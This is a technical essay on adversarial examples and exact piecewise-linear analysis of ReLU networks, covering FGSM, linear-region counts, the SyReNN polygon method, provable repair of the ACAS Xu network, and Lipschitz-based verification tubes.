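Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear classifier has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Suppose a class's score is w · x, a weighted sum of the image's pixels. Changing the image by η changes the score by w · η. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the score then changes by εmn.

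For 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, that change in the score is 3.9. If each pixel instead moves by the same 0.1 but up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the score then typically changes by only εm√n, or 0.14.

A neural network has no single list of weights from pixels to scores, but its gradient plays the same role near a given image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore uses the change

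η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the training loss, which rises as the correct class's probability falls. This takes only one gradient. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a softmax classifier with no hidden layers to 99.9%. It raised that of a maxout network, whose neurons each return the largest of several affine functions, to 89.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas others had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They cited the success of such a crude attack as evidence. They also found that different models often make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an altered image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

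### Counting pieces on the way to an attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur took this explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial copy lie in the same linear region, so that the line between them has no breakpoints. To check, they took test images for which FGSM changed the label, counted the pieces on the line from each image to its FGSM copy, and divided by the line's length to get a density. They did the same for lines from each image to a copy with a random change of equal size.

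In one example, an FGSM change of 3% switches the network's classification from "bird" to "cat". There are 212.6 pieces per unit length in the FGSM direction and 129.5 in a random direction. If 3% means a change of 0.03 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 image, the FGSM line is about 1.7 long and has roughly 350 pieces.

They repeated the comparison on networks trained to resist attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) training attacks each training image with several small gradient steps and trains the network on the result. DiffAI over-approximates the set of outputs the network can produce on a small region around each training image, and trains the network so that every output in that set is correct. The table gives the density in the FGSM direction divided by the density in the random direction.

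| Dataset | Training | Median ratio | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99–1.76 |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92–1.38 |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 | 0.97–1.51 |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 1.78 | 1.60–2.02 |
| CIFAR10 | DiffAI | 1.67 | 1.47–2.03 |
| CIFAR10 | PGD | 1.84 | 1.65–2.10 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions. If the number of pieces is a fair measure of nonlinearity, the CIFAR10 results clearly support this. The MNIST results are weaker, because about a quarter of the ratios for the ordinary network and more than half of those for DiffAI are below 1.

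### Which version of the explanation fails

The counts refute the claim that both images share a linear region, at least for these networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) relies on a shared region to prove that adversarial examples exist for a two-class ReLU network. If the network's output is 0.5 and its gradient has length 10, moving the input 0.05 against the gradient brings the output to zero, and moving it slightly further changes the label. The proof works only if the region extends that far. Hanin and Rolnick expected adversarial examples to usually lie outside the region, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels.

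But the linear explanation can hold even if the line crosses more than one linear region. Goodfellow and colleagues knew about the bends, since they plotted a maxout network's scores along an FGSM line and called them "conspicuously piecewise linear". They required only that the direction have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and that ε be large enough. Their weaker claim is that the gradient at the image remains a useful guide to how the loss changes along most of the line.

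Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls at rates between 3 and 5 per unit of α across the line's 350 pieces. The label must then change somewhere between α = 0.4 and α = 0.67. The two images are hundreds of regions apart, but the linear explanation still describes what happened. The piece count could be the same if the margin rose and fell wildly.

Sotoudeh and Thakur noticed that sharing a region was a stronger assumption than necessary, so they also checked whether the gradient stays roughly constant. They compared the gradient on each piece with the gradient at the original image. The average difference, weighted by the length of each piece, was over 250%.

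This is better evidence against the explanation than the counts. It suggests that the gradient at the image is a poor predictor of how the network behaves along the line. But it doesn't show whether moving in the FGSM direction still increases the loss. Suppose an image has two pixels and its gradient is (1, 1), so that FGSM raises both equally. If the gradient later becomes (3.5, −1.5), it has changed by 250% of its original length, but the loss still rises at a rate of 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, as before. If it becomes (−1.5, −1.5), it has also changed by 250%, but now the loss is falling. In an image with thousands of pixels, the gradient can change in many ways that don't affect how fast the loss rises along the line.

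The softmax may also account for some of the 250%. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the gradient at the image as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss rather than of a score. With two classes, the loss gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, so it grows by 250% when that probability rises from 10% to 35%, even if the scores change linearly along the line. They don't say whether they used the loss or the scores for the comparison.

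A more direct test would compare the slope of the margin on each piece with its slope at the image. ExactLine already provides the scores at every breakpoint, so this would take almost no extra computation. If the slopes stayed similar, the weaker claim would hold for that line, however many pieces there were.

The linear explanation may even account for the higher density in FGSM directions. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel in a neuron's weighted sum, while FGSM changes the pixels so that their effects add up in the final score, and probably also in many of the neurons that contribute to it. We would then expect more breakpoints on the FGSM line, because a neuron is more likely to switch when its input changes more. Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't test this.

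### Do more pieces mean more curvature?

A function can have many pieces and still be almost straight. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, over 1,000 equal pieces with slopes that alternate between 1.01 and 0.99. It stays within 0.00001 of a straight line. ReLU(2α − 1) also rises from 0 to 1 and has only two pieces, but it is 0.5 below that line at α = 1/2.

Networks with random weights are nearly linear even though they have many linear pieces along a line. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random networks whose layers get narrower. In most of these networks, most inputs have an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the input's length and d is its number of dimensions, and small gradient steps find it. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in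 Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this result to a wide range of layer widths for networks of constant depth. Their proof shows that the adversarial examples arise because the networks are very close to linear. Training could make a network less linear.

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) compared piece density in trained networks with a measure they call absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along a line and the straight line joining its values at the two ends. They computed both on 1,024 paths, each made of straight lines between shifted copies of a CIFAR training image. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and its training. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the paths in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

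The number of pieces and the deviation sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Gamba and colleagues trained a ResNet18 classifier with altered copies of its training images, the deviation fell on nearly every path, but the number of pieces fell on only about 3% of them. Making the network wider steadily increased the number of pieces, while the deviation rose to a peak and then fell, because neighbouring regions computed increasingly similar functions. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) likewise found that they could group a network's regions into clusters and keep much of its accuracy.

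These results show that a density ratio of 1.78 is weak evidence that the FGSM lines bend more than random ones. They don't show that the FGSM lines were nearly straight, because none of these paths led to adversarial examples. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a more suitable measure on the FGSM line itself. It increases the attack size in steps and sums the squared gaps between the correct class's score and a straight line. This measure doesn't count bends that cancel out, and it also works for networks that aren't piecewise-linear.

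### Fewer pieces in robust networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur also noticed that networks trained to resist attacks often had fewer pieces on the same lines. The next table gives the median density in the ordinary network divided by the density in the robust one, so numbers above 1 mean the robust network had fewer pieces.

| Dataset | Direction | Ordinary ÷ DiffAI | Ordinary ÷ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 3.05 | 0.88 |
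| MNIST | Random | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 | FGSM | 3.37 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR10 | Random | 3.43 | 1.51 |

They summarise this as "up to 5×" fewer pieces. That figure is close to the upper end of the DiffAI results on CIFAR10, where a quarter of the FGSM ratios were above 4.94. A typical DiffAI network had about a third as many pieces as an ordinary one. PGD training reduced the density of pieces less on CIFAR10, and on MNIST it increased the density by 14% in the FGSM direction and 25% in the random one. Their conclusion that adversarial training makes networks more linear is therefore too broad.

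Piece counts haven't shown whether fewer pieces make a network more robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both. Few pieces alone can't make a network robust. The scores of a softmax classifier with no hidden layers have only one piece on any line, yet FGSM fooled such a classifier on 99.9% of images because its scores were too steep.

Gentle slopes could be the common cause, since they keep most neurons stable near an image and keep the scores from moving far. DiffAI also encourages stable neurons directly, because neurons that might switch loosen its over-approximation and make it harder to keep every output in it correct. PGD training doesn't directly encourage stable neurons, which would explain its smaller and less consistent effect. This explanation fits the table, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

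Finding few pieces along short lines that start at an image would also fit the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer can be constant near each training image and still give different images different outputs, which a linear model can't do. Such a network would be flat around each image and bend mostly between images, so these short lines would have few pieces even though the network as a whole was far from linear.

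Later work on region density is consistent with these results but does not establish the cause. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) relates the density of regions near the data to the network's total variation, a measure of how much its output changes across the input space, and suggests that networks with lower density may be more robust. It also cites experiments in which networks that lost regions during training tended to become nearly piecewise constant, the flat pattern described above. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) measures both local density and accuracy under attack, but a correlation between them could still come from the slopes. To test this, researchers would need to reduce the number of pieces while keeping the slopes the same, then check whether the network became harder to fool.

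## Does exactness survive on planes and curves?

Exact analysis also works on two-dimensional slices of the input space, where the pieces are polygons instead of segments, but it becomes impractical in three or more dimensions. It generally fails on curves, such as the path an image follows as it rotates, but we can replace a curve with short segments and bound the error.

### Cutting a polygon

SyReNN, the 2021 software by Sotoudeh and Thakur, extends ExactLine to polygons. It stores each polygon as a list of corners in counter-clockwise order. At a ReLU layer, it looks for a neuron whose input is positive at one corner and negative at another. It finds the two points on the polygon's boundary where that input changes sign, using the same formula as on a segment, and cuts the polygon in two along the straight line between them. It repeats this until no neuron's input changes sign inside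 any polygon, then moves on to the next layer.

We can do this by hand for the insect network and its square plot of land. At the corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 3), the first neuron receives 1, −2, −1.25 and 1.75, so it switches at (1, 0) on the bottom edge and at (1.75, 3) on the top edge.

| Neuron | Cut across the plot | Polygons so far |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) to (1.75, 3) | 2 |
| h₂ | (1, 0) to (0, 2) | 3 |
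| h₃ | (0, 1) to (3, 1) | 6 |
| h₄ | None | 6 |

The scores are affine within each polygon, so any boundary between "habitable" and "uninhabitable" inside a polygon is straight. Along the diagonal walk across this plot, the label changed only once, from habitable to uninhabitable. But the polygons contain a second habitable patch, with corners at (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 2) and (1.5, 1). It covers two ninths of the plot, and the diagonal misses it.

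### Why the method stops at two dimensions

Neighbouring corners in SyReNN's list always share an edge, so the list of corners is also a list of edges. The corners of a solid can't be listed this way, so after each cut the program would have to work out which corners share an edge and which edges surround each face. Shapes with more dimensions also have faces of every dimension between these and the full shape. If corners, edges and the shape itself all count as faces, a square has 9, a cube has 27 and a ten-dimensional cube has 59,049.

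Sotoudeh and Thakur tried higher-dimensional versions and found that keeping track of the faces added too much overhead. They know of no equally compact way to store shapes with more than two dimensions.

The number of pieces also grows with the slice's dimension. For random networks, theory predicts that it is roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of that dimension. The ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which suggests on the order of 300², or 90,000, pieces on a plane and 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, across all five inputs. These figures ignore constant factors, but no constant is likely to make the second one manageable. Even on a plane, the algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, though Sotoudeh and Thakur did not encounter this in practice.

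### Exact maps of an aircraft's advice

To map the ACAS Xu network's advice, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the intruder's distance and angle and fixed the other three inputs: its relative heading and the two speeds. They compared SyReNN with DeepPoly, whose linear bounds could not determine the advice for any part of the map when it analyzed the whole map at once. So they divided the map into a grid and ran DeepPoly on each cell. The table gives the running times for a slow, head-on encounter.

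| Method | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SyReNN | 10.9 | Exact, with 33,200 pieces |
| DeepPoly, 25² cells | 9.1 | Most of the interesting area undecided |
| DeepPoly, 55² cells | 43.2 | Approximate |
| DeepPoly, 100² cells | 141.3 | Usable, but still imprecise near the boundaries |

Across all eight encounters they tested, SyReNN took 10 to 13 seconds and the finest grid took 128 to 153.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepPoly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, acknowledge that its designers intended it for yes-or-no questions about small, high-dimensional regions, not for maps of large, two-dimensional ones. An even grid also wastes computation on cells far from any boundary. A verifier that split only the undecided cells would need fewer cells, though it would still leave a thin undecided strip along each boundary.

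A slice can also contain curves of practical interest, such as the one an intruder traces as it flies past. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the other three inputs stay fixed, so the whole curve lies in one slice and the exact map covers it.

If a network has only two inputs, a two-dimensional slice can cover its whole input region. One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples is a controller that keeps a pendulum upright, using its position and angular velocity. They computed every state the pendulum could reach after each step and checked whether it ever dipped below the horizontal. On three controllers, their method checked significantly more steps than the verifier ReluPlex in the same time, and it found a counterexample for one of them. Such a proof covers only the steps checked.

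*SplineCam* (Humayun et al., 2023) also computes exact two-dimensional slices of piecewise-linear networks. According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), a graphics processor can do everything except the search for regions, which makes the method feasible for large networks. A figure in the 2024 paper shows a slice through a five-layer network that classifies 64-by-64-pixel photographs of cats. In that slice, the boundary between Egyptian and tabby cats is a single flat boundary from the last layer that the earlier layers fold many times.

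Humayun and colleagues found that statistics about the pieces varied little between randomly oriented slices. They suggest that one slice may be enough to describe how finely a network divides a part of its input space. This doesn't extend to adversarial directions, since FGSM lines on CIFAR10 crossed more pieces than random ones. Two slices with similar piece counts can also have different labels.

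### Repairing a network from its corners

The obvious way to correct a fault found on one of these maps is to change the weights until the output is right at every corner of every piece. If the allowed outputs form a convex set, a piece whose corners are all correct is correct everywhere.

Changing a weight usually moves the pieces as well. In the small network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), changing one weight moved a breakpoint from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The new network can then break the rule at a breakpoint that nobody checked.

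Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this with a "decoupled" network, which has two copies of every weight. The first copy determines which neurons are on, and the second computes the output using that on/off pattern. The copies start out equal, so the network behaves as before. A repair changes only the second copy, so every piece stays where it was.

They also change only one layer at a time. The output at each corner is then an affine function of the changed weights, whereas changes in two layers would multiply each other. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change that satisfies the requirements at every corner, or prove that no change to that layer satisfies them.

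Suppose the small network's output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original output starts at −0.5, falls to −1 at x = 1 and remains at −1. The smallest repair reduces the second neuron's weight from 1 to 0.8 in the second copy. The output is then −0.4 at x = 0.5, −0.8 at x = 1 and −0.7 at x = 1.5, so it stays within the limits throughout the interval.

The linear program has to check x = 1 twice, once for each neighbouring piece, because a decoupled network can jump there. If we changed the first neuron from x − 1 to 2x − 1 in the second copy only, its output would jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1, where the first copy turns it on. An ordinary ReLU network can't jump like this. The last affine layer needs no second copy, because no neuron comes after it, so changing it can't move any piece.

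### What the repairs achieved

In *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, Sotoudeh and Thakur used an earlier version of this idea on three faults in the ACAS Xu network: the pockets of strong turns, the bands of weak-left advice behind the aircraft, and an asymmetrical boundary between strong left and strong right. Their program changed one weight at a time, choosing the change that satisfied the most corner requirements. They then tested the repaired networks on a second slice, in which both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster.

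| Repair | Requirements met on the repaired slice | Requirements met on the faster slice |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% → 99.994% | 99.3% → 99.7% |
| Bands | 99.6% → 99.98% | 99.7% → 99.8% |
| Symmetry | 88.5% → 97.0% | 88.9% → 95.6% |

Changing as few as five of about 13,000 weights was often enough to correct the visible fault. But none of the three repairs met every requirement, so none is proven correct across its whole slice. The percentages count corners, which are denser where the pieces are small, so they don't measure what share of the map is correct.

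The linear programs in the 2021 repair paper do give proofs. In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy copy of it. They compared this with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on points sampled from the same lines.

| Network | Accuracy on foggy test images | Accuracy on clear test images | Repair time (seconds) | Proved on all 100 lines |
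|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.5% | 96.5% | – | No |
| Repair of layer 2 | 62.4% | 94.1% | 656 | Yes |
| Repair of layer 3 | 65.5% | 90.6% | 18 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, better setting | 79.5% | 93.3% | 1.6 | No |
| Fine-tuning, worse setting | 57.2% | 65.1% | 3.1 | No |

With the better setting, fine-tuning was faster than the repair and did much better on new foggy images. The repair's advantages are that it comes with a guarantee and doesn't require a search for a good setting. Finding the pieces on all 100 lines took only one second, so one could also fine-tune first, check the lines exactly and train again on any failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur considered such a loop in 2019 but rejected it as inefficient and not guaranteed to finish.

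In another experiment, they repaired a different ACAS Xu network that violated a known safety rule. Repairing it on ten planes through the input space took 21 seconds. The repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and introduced no errors on 5,466 inputs that had been correct. The full rule covers a five-dimensional region, so repairing the ten planes doesn't prove that the network follows the rule everywhere.

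The safety rule allows either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express this "or". Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required each corner to get whichever of the two had scored higher there before the repair. This proves the rule on a piece only if all its corners get the same advisory. Otherwise a third advisory could still win in the middle, as the second class did between points with scores (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3). Cutting each piece where the two allowed advisories tie would prevent this.

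Later methods removed some of these restrictions. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) repairs a network without adding a second copy of the weights, and reports better efficiency and generalisation than the 2021 method. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) replaces exact pieces with output bounds that depend on the new weights. It uses these bounds to make image classifiers and BERT, a small language model, robust to small changes in their inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses bounds. For each person in its repair set, it bounds the values entering the last layer for all similar people, then changes that layer so that they all get the same decision.

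Bounds can cover full-dimensional regions, which would take too much computation to cover using corners, but loose bounds can rule out a repair that would have worked. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees correct labels only for a finite set of images, so the guarantee doesn't cover a line between two of them. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) enforces limits on gradients instead of outputs, including limits on integrated gradients in the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

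### Image changes that follow a straight line

Many changes to an image depend on one setting, such as the amount of fog or the angle of rotation. ExactLine can analyse such a change directly if the pixels all change in fixed proportion to one another, because the images then lie on a straight line.

| Change | Path through the input space |
|---|---|
| Adding the same amount to every pixel | Straight until a pixel reaches black or white |
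| Blending with another image | Straight |
| Blending with a fixed, blurred copy | Straight |
| Widening a Gaussian blur | Curved |
| Rotating | Curved |

Exact analysis still works when a brightness increase turns pixels pure white. Capping a pixel's value v at 1 is the same as computing 1 − ReLU(1 − v), so we can add the cap to the network as an extra layer. If a pixel starts at 0.9 and the brightness rises by 0.3, this layer adds a breakpoint a third of the way along the line, where the pixel reaches 1.

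The fog lines in the repair experiment blend in one fog pattern at different strengths. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so images of a street scene in thickening fog would follow a curve rather than a straight line.

Blurring a photograph can trace either a straight line or a curve. Blending the photograph with a blurred copy gives a straight line of partly blurred photographs. Gradually widening a Gaussian blur gives a curve, because the blur averages nearby pixels with weights that fall off with distance, and widening it changes the proportions of those weights. A pixel two steps away gets about 0.2% of the weight of an adjacent pixel when the width is 0.5 pixels, and about 22% when the width is 1.

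### Why rotation defeats the method

The ACAS Xu network takes the intruder's angle as an input, so an intruder that circles the aircraft at a fixed distance traces a straight line in the network's input space. An image classifier takes pixels as input, and their values don't change linearly as an image rotates.

Consider an image that brightens evenly from left to right, with brightness 0.5 + 0.5x for x from −1 to 1. As the image turns by an angle θ about its centre, the pixel in the middle of the right-hand edge has brightness

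0.5 + 0.5 cos θ,

which falls from 1 to 0.5 over a quarter turn. Suppose a neuron in the first layer switches when this pixel reaches 0.8. ExactLine's formula assumes a steady fall and puts the switch at α = 0.4, or 36°. It actually happens where cos θ = 0.6, at about 53°.

Adjusting the scale could correct this for one pixel, but the others follow different curves. If the image turns anticlockwise, the pixel in the middle of the top edge has brightness 0.5 + 0.5 sin θ. Both pixels are at 0.85 halfway through the quarter turn, but at 0.75 halfway along the straight line between the first and last images. No rotation of this image gives both pixels a value of 0.75, so the line contains images that aren't rotations of it.

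Every pixel in this image is a constant plus multiples of cos θ and sin θ, so its whole rotation lies in a plane, and SyReNN could analyse a polygon in that plane that contains it. Ordinary photographs have edges and textures, so their rotations generally don't fit in a plane.

### Covering a curve with short segments

We can still approximate a curve by joining closely spaced points on it with straight segments and running ExactLine on each segment. As with the straight-line approximation of tanh, the error in each pixel is at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of its second derivative, where h is now the spacing in radians. In the example, that value is at most 0.5, so with points one degree apart, 90 segments cover the quarter turn and no pixel is off by more than 0.00002.

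To turn this into a proof, we need a bound on how much such small errors can change the classifier's margin. Suppose the margin changes by at most L times the largest change in any pixel. If L is 1,000, the errors can change the margin by at most 0.02. So if the margin stays above 0.02 along all 90 segments, the label stays the same for every angle in the quarter turn.

If we only sampled the same angles, a pixel between samples one degree apart could differ from its value at the nearest sample by 0.004, which is more than 200 times the error with segments. Smaller spacing also reduces the error faster for segments, because the error on a segment shrinks with the square of its length. If L were 100 times larger, we would need 100 times as many samples but only ten times as many segments.

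Real images need more segments than this example. Image rotation commonly computes each new pixel from the four nearest original ones, and the pixel's path has a kink whenever those four change. The error bound doesn't hold across a kink, so a segment must end at each one. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, a quarter turn has kinks at several thousand angles. DeepG's limits on each pixel avoid the need to list these angles, but they also allow images that no rotation produces.

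## What does a verified line prove about the inputs around it?

A verified line proves that the inputs on it are safe, but not the inputs around it. In two or more dimensions, a line has no area or volume, so even a million safe lines leave almost all of a region unchecked. To extend the proof to inputs beside the line, we need a limit on how fast the network's output can change. A line can still disprove the claim that a region is safe, because one bad input in the region is enough.

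In the loan network, a small step off the line can change the approval score. A 25-year-old on the line from Q to R earns $40,000 and gets a score of 0.5, but a 25-year-old who earns $39,000 is off the line and gets zero.

### Safe blends and nearby failures

An image classifier can also give the same label to every point on a line but a different label to an image very close to that line. Suppose a classifier has two classes and 784 pixels, and its margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. If the margin is 1 for one image and 2 for another, every blend of the two has a margin between 1 and 2, so the label never changes along the line. But if we change each pixel of the first image by 0.026 in the direction that lowers the margin, the margin falls by 784 × 0.05 × 0.026 ≈ 1.02 and the label changes. Each pixel has changed by less than 3%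 of the range from black to white.

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) studied a network that distinguishes ships from planes using 200 numbers that summarise each image, instead of its pixels. They drew lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 89% of the lines stayed in the "ship" class. Every ship had such lines to at least 220 others. Yet one image was a straight-line distance of 0.178 from the decision boundary, while another was 2.14 away. Because the network's activation function was smooth, they checked closely spaced points along each line instead of computing exact pieces.

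Safe lines are common in larger classifiers too. For networks trained on ImageNet, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the straight path between two random validation images with the same label overwhelmingly keeps that label. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface on which every sampled point kept the label. This worked for all 6,000 loops they tried on six ImageNet classifiers. They point out that a class can occupy one large, connected region and still have its boundary very close to individual images. A safe line between two photographs of dogs is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since we would expect one even in a classifier that is easy to fool.

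Lines miss nearby failures because an image can change in so many directions. In the 784-pixel example, only movement along the list of weights changes the margin. A random direction in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so a random line must go about √d times the shortest distance to reach the boundary. This factor is 28 for 784 pixels and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that roughly the same factor applies to nonlinear classifiers if their boundaries are not too curved.

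Random planes are only slightly better than random lines. In a random slice with k dimensions, the factor is √(d/k), so it falls from 28 for a line to about 20 for a plane. This explains why maps of random slices can look reassuring. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows a random slice in which the boundary is very far from the image, and slices in other directions in which it is close.

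### From a line to a tube

Suppose the margin is at least m everywhere on the segment and changes by at most L per unit of distance. An input at a distance s from the nearest point on the segment then has a margin of at least m − Ls. This is positive as long as s is less than m/L, so every input closer to the segment than

m/L

keeps its class. These inputs form a tube around the segment, with rounded ends.

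We can get m from the breakpoints that ExactLine finds, because the smallest margin among them is also the smallest on the whole line. The tube can also be wider where the margin is larger. At a point with a margin of 3m, its radius is 3m/L.

In the loan example, the approval score is at least 1 from the age of 26 years and eight months onwards. If we count one year of age or $1,000 of income as one unit of distance, the score changes by at most √(1.7² + 1²) ≈ 1.97 per unit. Every applicant within 1/1.97 ≈ 0.51 units of this part of the line therefore has a positive score. This includes applicants who are the same age as someone on the line but earn about $500 less. The true limit is at least $1,000, but the tube is narrower because it covers the worst combination of changes in age and income.

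Published limits usually apply to the whole list of scores, not to the margin. If the list changes by at most K per unit of straight-line distance, the margin can change by up to √2 · K per unit, because one score may rise while another falls by the same amount. The radius is then m/(√2 · K), as given in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of such limits. If we measure distance by the largest change in any single number, the √2 becomes 2.

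### Why the proven tube is thin

A network's output is continuous, so a line with a positive margin always has a safe tube of some width around it. It is hard to prove that the tube is wide enough to be useful.

The product of the layers' largest stretches is often far too high an upper limit on L, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first number by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true L is 1, but the product is 100. With ten such pairs of layers, L is still 1 and the product is 10²⁰.

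Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured this effect in trained networks. For a small classifier with two inputs, the product was 389, while the steepest slope at a million sampled points was 144. For ResNet50, a deep ImageNet classifier, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they found. If the true tube around a line had a radius of 1, a proof using that product would guarantee a radius of only about 10⁻⁴⁰. Neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a tube that thin would contain practically no other images that a computer could store.

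The steepest slope in a sample is only a lower limit on L, so the network could be much steeper elsewhere. Khromov and Singh searched for steeper places in a related network, ResNet18, by blending the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at the blends were typically less than twice as large. This suggests that most of the gap comes from the product, but it doesn't prove a smaller L. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, and even for random ReLU networks, the upper and lower limits proved in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) move apart exponentially with depth.

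We get a better result if L only has to hold near the line. Luo and colleagues note that exact local values are available only for small networks, and that some popular estimates for larger ones are based on samples and aren't proven bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes proven upper bounds for fully connected networks on a ball of inputs, in time that grows linearly with depth. When the ball is very small, the bound is close to the network's actual slope at the ball's centre.

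A chain of such balls could extend the proof from a line to a tube around it. For a segment of length 10, 63 balls of radius 0.1, with their centres 0.16 apart, contain the tube of radius 0.06. If L is at most m/0.06 in every ball, the tube is safe. Xu and Sivaranjani did not try this, and a full-dimensional verifier might do better by bounding the margin in each ball directly, without using L. Exact analysis of the line would still show where the margin is smallest and the proof is most likely to fail.

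### Covering a region with lines

With enough tubes, we could fill a whole region. Suppose the region is a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1, and all the lines are parallel to one edge. Seen end-on, the lines are points in a cube with n − 1 dimensions. If we put them on a square grid with spacing g, the farthest point from any line is at the centre of a grid cell, at a distance of g√(n − 1)/2. For every point to be within r of a line, g can be at most 2r/√(n − 1), so the number of lines is about

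(√(n − 1)/(2r))^(n − 1).

The table uses r = 0.05 and assumes 0.2 seconds per line, the time that the smallest CIFAR10 network took.

| Input dimensions | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 200 | 40 seconds |
| 4 | 5,200 | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 160,000 | 9 hours |
| 6 | 5.6 million | 13 days |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹³ | 125,000 years |
| 784 | 10¹⁹¹⁶ | – |

Covering a region this way is therefore practical with up to four inputs and possible with five or six, especially on several computers, but it is infeasible for images. Thinner tubes require many more lines. With five inputs, halving r multiplies the number of lines by 16.

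Arranging the lines better than in a square grid can't reduce their number much. With five inputs, each tube has a four-dimensional cross-section with a volume of about 0.00003, so any arrangement needs at least 32,000 parallel lines. With ten inputs, the minimum is about 155 billion.

Even where covering the inputs with lines is feasible, using single points may take less computation. The argument about m and L also applies to balls around single points, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verifier that uses a limit like L to reduce its search to a finite grid. With five inputs and r = 0.05, a square grid needs about 5.6 million points, or 35 for each line. ExactLine carries every breakpoint through the network, so a line with more than a few dozen pieces probably takes more computation than the 35 points it replaces.

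### Searching lines for counterexamples

Sotoudeh and Thakur suggested searching lines before calling a complete verifier but didn't test the idea, and no one appears to have published a test since. We can estimate when it would help by comparing it with the searches that verifiers already use.

One of these is random sampling, which the verifier in *PEREGRiNN* (2020) tries first. It runs the network at random points in the input region and stops if any of them violates the property. Suppose the violations fill a cube whose sides are a tenth as long as the region's. With five inputs, a random point has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in the cube, while a random line parallel to one of the edges has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it, which is ten times as likely. If the violations spanned only a thousandth of the region's width along the line, the line would be a thousand times as likely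 as a point to find them. Lines are therefore most useful for finding very thin regions of violations in networks with few inputs, such as the stretch of "strong left" advice that samples missed in the ACAS Xu network.

For images, gradient attacks are much more effective than searching random lines. In the 784-pixel example, FGSM uses one gradient to find a change of 0.026 per pixel that alters the label. On a line that moves every pixel by up to 0.1 with random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the chance that they add up to the required change of 1 is less than one in ten billion.

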